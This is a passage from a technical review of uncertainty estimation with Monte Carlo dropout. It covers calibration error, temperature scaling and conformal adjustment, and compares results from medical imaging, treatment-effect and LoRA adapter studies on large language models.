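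Wong and colleagues also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, which is hard to accept. Their calculation includes voxels with an average probability below 0.1 only if they are truly tumour. The lowest bins therefore contain only missed tumour, and the gap between predicted probability and actual tumour frequency there is close to 1. In the other bins about 40% of voxels were tumour, so the gap can't exceed about 0.6. For the overall ECE to reach 0.915, roughly four fifths of the counted voxels would have to be missed tumour, which doesn't fit an average Dice score of 0.714. The entropy figures are better evidence of overconfidence because they don't depend on this selection.

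Averaging the entropy over a patient's scan gave a usable indication of segmentation quality for SegResNet. The median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.925 in the quarter of patients with the lowest entropy and 0.835 in the quarter with the highest. A hospital could check the high-entropy scans first, though many of their segmentations would be reasonably good. It would also need a separate threshold for each network. One patient in UNet-Res's highest quarter had a Dice score of only 0.552 and an entropy of 0.179, well below SegResNet's average entropy of 0.296 for the whole tumour.

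### Chest X-rays

*Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) compared MC dropout with a mean-field Gaussian network of the same basic design. The networks classified chest X-rays as pneumonia, COVID-19 or no finding, with 39,580 images for training and 8,483 for testing.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy-versus-uncertainty score | Uncertainty gap |
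|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field Gaussian | 95% | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| MC dropout | 93% | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The accuracy-versus-uncertainty score is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, using a threshold for certainty. The uncertainty gap is the average entropy of wrong predictions minus that of right ones. Dropout did better on both, but neither result shows that it was better at finding errors.

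The Gaussian network was wrong on only 5% of images, so most of the 57% that lowered its score must have been correct predictions labelled uncertain. At the same accuracy, a network that labelled every prediction certain would score 0.95 without flagging any errors. Doubling every entropy would double the entropy gap but leave the ranking unchanged. An AUROC for wrong predictions would have settled whether the uncertainties point to the errors, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. Differences in accuracy make such comparisons even harder, as they did in the retinopathy comparison of dropout with a Bayesian network.

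### Correcting the level after training

If the ranking is good and only the level is wrong, a small set of held-out cases is enough to correct it. For classifiers, the simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by the number $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on those cases. With two classes and a difference $f$ between the raw outputs, the confidence becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|f|/T}} .$$

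With $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.98 falls to 0.88, and one of 0.88 falls to 0.73. The order stays the same. With MC dropout, one divides the outputs of each pass by $T$ before averaging, which can change the order slightly.

For regression, conformal adjustment widens or narrows the intervals until they cover a chosen share of held-out cases. In a common version, one computes for each held-out case

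$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - \bar{y}_i|}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\sigma_i$ the stated standard deviation. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90%, one takes the 90th smallest $s_i$ and calls it $s$. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $s$ times its stated standard deviation. If $s$ is 4.1, the intervals become two and a half times as wide as the Gaussian value of 1.64 would make them. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average, without assuming a Gaussian or a correct posterior, as long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

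Conformal adjustment worked well in Doyle's *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025). A twin network estimates the effect of a treatment on an individual. A shared encoder processes the person's characteristics, and two separate heads predict the outcome with and without treatment. Doyle used a drop rate of 0.2 and 1,000 passes on artificial data, where the true effects are known. The adjustment cut the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.005 on one data generator and from 0.130 to 0.022 on another.

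The study also measured the rank correlation between each method's variance and its error, and compared dropout with an ensemble of five networks. The generators differed in how far the test data had shifted from the training data.

| Shift | MC dropout | Dropout in the encoder only | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

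The ensemble was far better under strong shift and almost useless otherwise. Doyle suggests that its networks had converged to nearly the same function when the shift was weaker, so their disagreement no longer tracked the error. Dropout still produces variation in that case, and some of it was informative. Turning off the masks in the heads improved the ranking under moderate or strong shift, so some of their variance was noise.

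### Why recalibration can't supply a missing difference

Conformal adjustment multiplies every standard deviation by the same number, so it doesn't change these rank correlations. This matters most when dropout's standard deviations vary little between inputs, as in the tests with a gap in the training data.

Suppose dropout gives a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar inputs and 1.0 in a gap in the training data. If all the held-out cases are familiar, the adjustment gives a 95% interval of ±0.39, which covers 95% of outcomes for familiar inputs but only about 30% in the gap. If a tenth of the held-out cases come from the gap, the interval grows to ±0.68. It then covers 95% of cases overall, including nearly all the familiar ones but only half of those in the gap. In both cases the interval has the same width for every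 input, so the user can't tell from it which inputs are unfamiliar.

Xu and colleagues similarly object that temperature scaling treats all cases alike. They use one temperature to sharpen confident predictions and another to soften doubtful ones. This can only widen differences that the network's predictions already show. They tested a Gaussian network, trained with an extra loss term for uncertainty, on 8,500 X-rays showing conditions outside its three classes, such as emphysema. The AUROC for telling these from familiar X-rays rose only from 0.711 to 0.745.

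Dropout's variance can also predict errors well but be poor at identifying unfamiliar inputs. Doyle's study used records of real twins with an artificially biased training sample. The variance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error, but its AUROC for picking out the 20% of cases in the sparsest regions was only between 0.54 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Large language models and dropout added afterwards

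The variational argument requires training with dropout, but developers of large language models have largely stopped using dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. The drop rate was 0.5 in the original 2012 work, 0.3 in the first transformer, and 0.1 in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The report on Meta's LLaMA mentions no dropout. Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, and large models have little chance to overfit because they are usually trained on each piece of text only once.

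Liu and colleagues checked this by training models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with drop rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The models without dropout predicted held-out text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, though all the models were small by current standards. Dropout may also return if developers run short of text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested drop rates up to 0.4 and found that high rates hurt when the training data repeated little, but greatly reduced the damage from extreme repetition. The paper covers both ordinary networks and ones that activate only some of their parts for each word.

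Switching dropout on at test time in a model trained without it is not variational inference. The spread of predictions across passes then measures only how sensitive the output is to removing units, though this sensitivity may still correlate with error.

Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this practice in regression. The weights have never adapted to missing units, so predictions deteriorate quickly as the drop rate rises. At very low rates the predictions survive, but the spread is much too small. They therefore multiply the variance by a factor computed from $N$ held-out cases:

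$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} .$$

On eight small regression data sets, dropout added after training did about as well as dropout used during training, or better. The networks had only 50 or 100 hidden units, and training with dropout made them underfit. On the harder task of counting people in crowd photographs, only drop rates between 0.001 and 0.01 were usable. Even after rescaling, the average difference between stated and actual coverage was above 0.3 in most cases, where 0.5 is the worst possible value.

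The formula for $C$ suggests one way this can happen. If nine cases have a ratio of 1 and a tenth has a ratio of 991, then $C$ is 100, and the intervals for the first nine become ten times too wide. Ledda and colleagues reduced the error by adjusting the factor again, this time to match the coverage, which made the likelihood slightly worse. They didn't test classifiers or language models.

### Dropout in low-rank adapters

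Most research on dropout uncertainty in language models avoids the problem by applying it only to a small trainable addition. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, called the rank. In one set-up for Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters have 4.5 million parameters, compared with the model's eight billion. Developers usually train adapters on small data sets for several rounds, so dropout still makes sense for them. For example, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses the adapter's dropout layer, with a drop rate of 0.1 and 20 passes. The variational reading can then apply to part of the adapter, while the billions of original weights have no uncertainty.

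Two studies compare this kind of dropout with other methods on multiple-choice questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama-2-7B. The table gives the ECE (lower is better) on a small version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. It also gives the ECE for adapters trained on school-level science questions and tested on subjects unlike them.

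| Method | Llama 3.1, WinoGrande | Llama 3.1, college chemistry | Llama 2, WinoGrande | Llama 2, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.342 |
| MC dropout | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.295 | 0.335 |
| Ensemble | 0.147 | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.290 |
| Temperature scaling | – | – | 0.128 | 0.174 |
| Laplace | 0.042 | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.176 |
| Variational Gaussian | 0.088 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.164 |

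The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the loss to set its width. The variational Gaussian (BLoB) learns its widths during training. The Llama 3.1 ensemble consists of separately trained adapters, while the Llama 2 ensemble uses versions saved during a single training run.

Dropout hardly improved on the plain adapter. In Zhang and colleagues' tests it lowered the ECE on all ten test sets, but mostly by less than 0.02, and the ensemble, Laplace and variational Gaussian methods did better on every one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling more than halved the ECE on WinoGrande without extra passes. On mathematics problems with a 14-billion-parameter model, dropout reduced the ECE only from 0.122 to 0.119, while Laplace reduced it to 0.071.

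The case for Laplace is less clear on other measures. Its log-likelihood was worse than dropout's on five of the ten test sets in Zhang and colleagues' results, but better on all six of Lin and colleagues' main tests. The variational Gaussian beat dropout on log-likelihood throughout both studies.

The formula for identical units suggests why dropout has so little effect here. Adapter dropout usually acts on the inputs to $A$, and a layer in a model of this size has about 4,000 of them. If all the inputs contributed equally, a drop rate of 0.1 would give the adapter's correction a relative standard deviation of about 0.5%. Real contributions are unequal and partly cancel each other, so the actual spread is larger, but probably still small.

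Masks can work much better in a different place. Zhang and colleagues switch the $r$ components of the adapter on and off:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j ,$$

where $b_j$ is a column of $B$, $a_j$ is a row of $A$, and each $z_j$ is 0 or 1. With only eight components, the same formula gives a relative standard deviation of 12% at a drop rate of 0.1. Their method also learns the probability of each switch, which adds just 520 parameters. As in Maeda's reading of dropout, the masks are the unknown quantities and the weights are ordinary settings.

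The ECE was 0.078 on WinoGrande and 0.146 on chemistry, about as good as the variational Gaussian. So dropout's poor results with adapters aren't explained by its masks allowing only two values. Learning the probabilities also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues instead switched off a fixed number of components at random, the results were worse even with the best number, which differed from task to task. However, replacing the random switches with their average values at prediction time still gave competitive results, so part of the benefit comes from training with the masks rather than from variation between passes.

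All these comparisons concern the level of confidence, and neither study reports whether dropout's uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this for other methods on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, but left out MC dropout. Their own method had an AUROC of 0.821 and the variational Gaussian 0.819.
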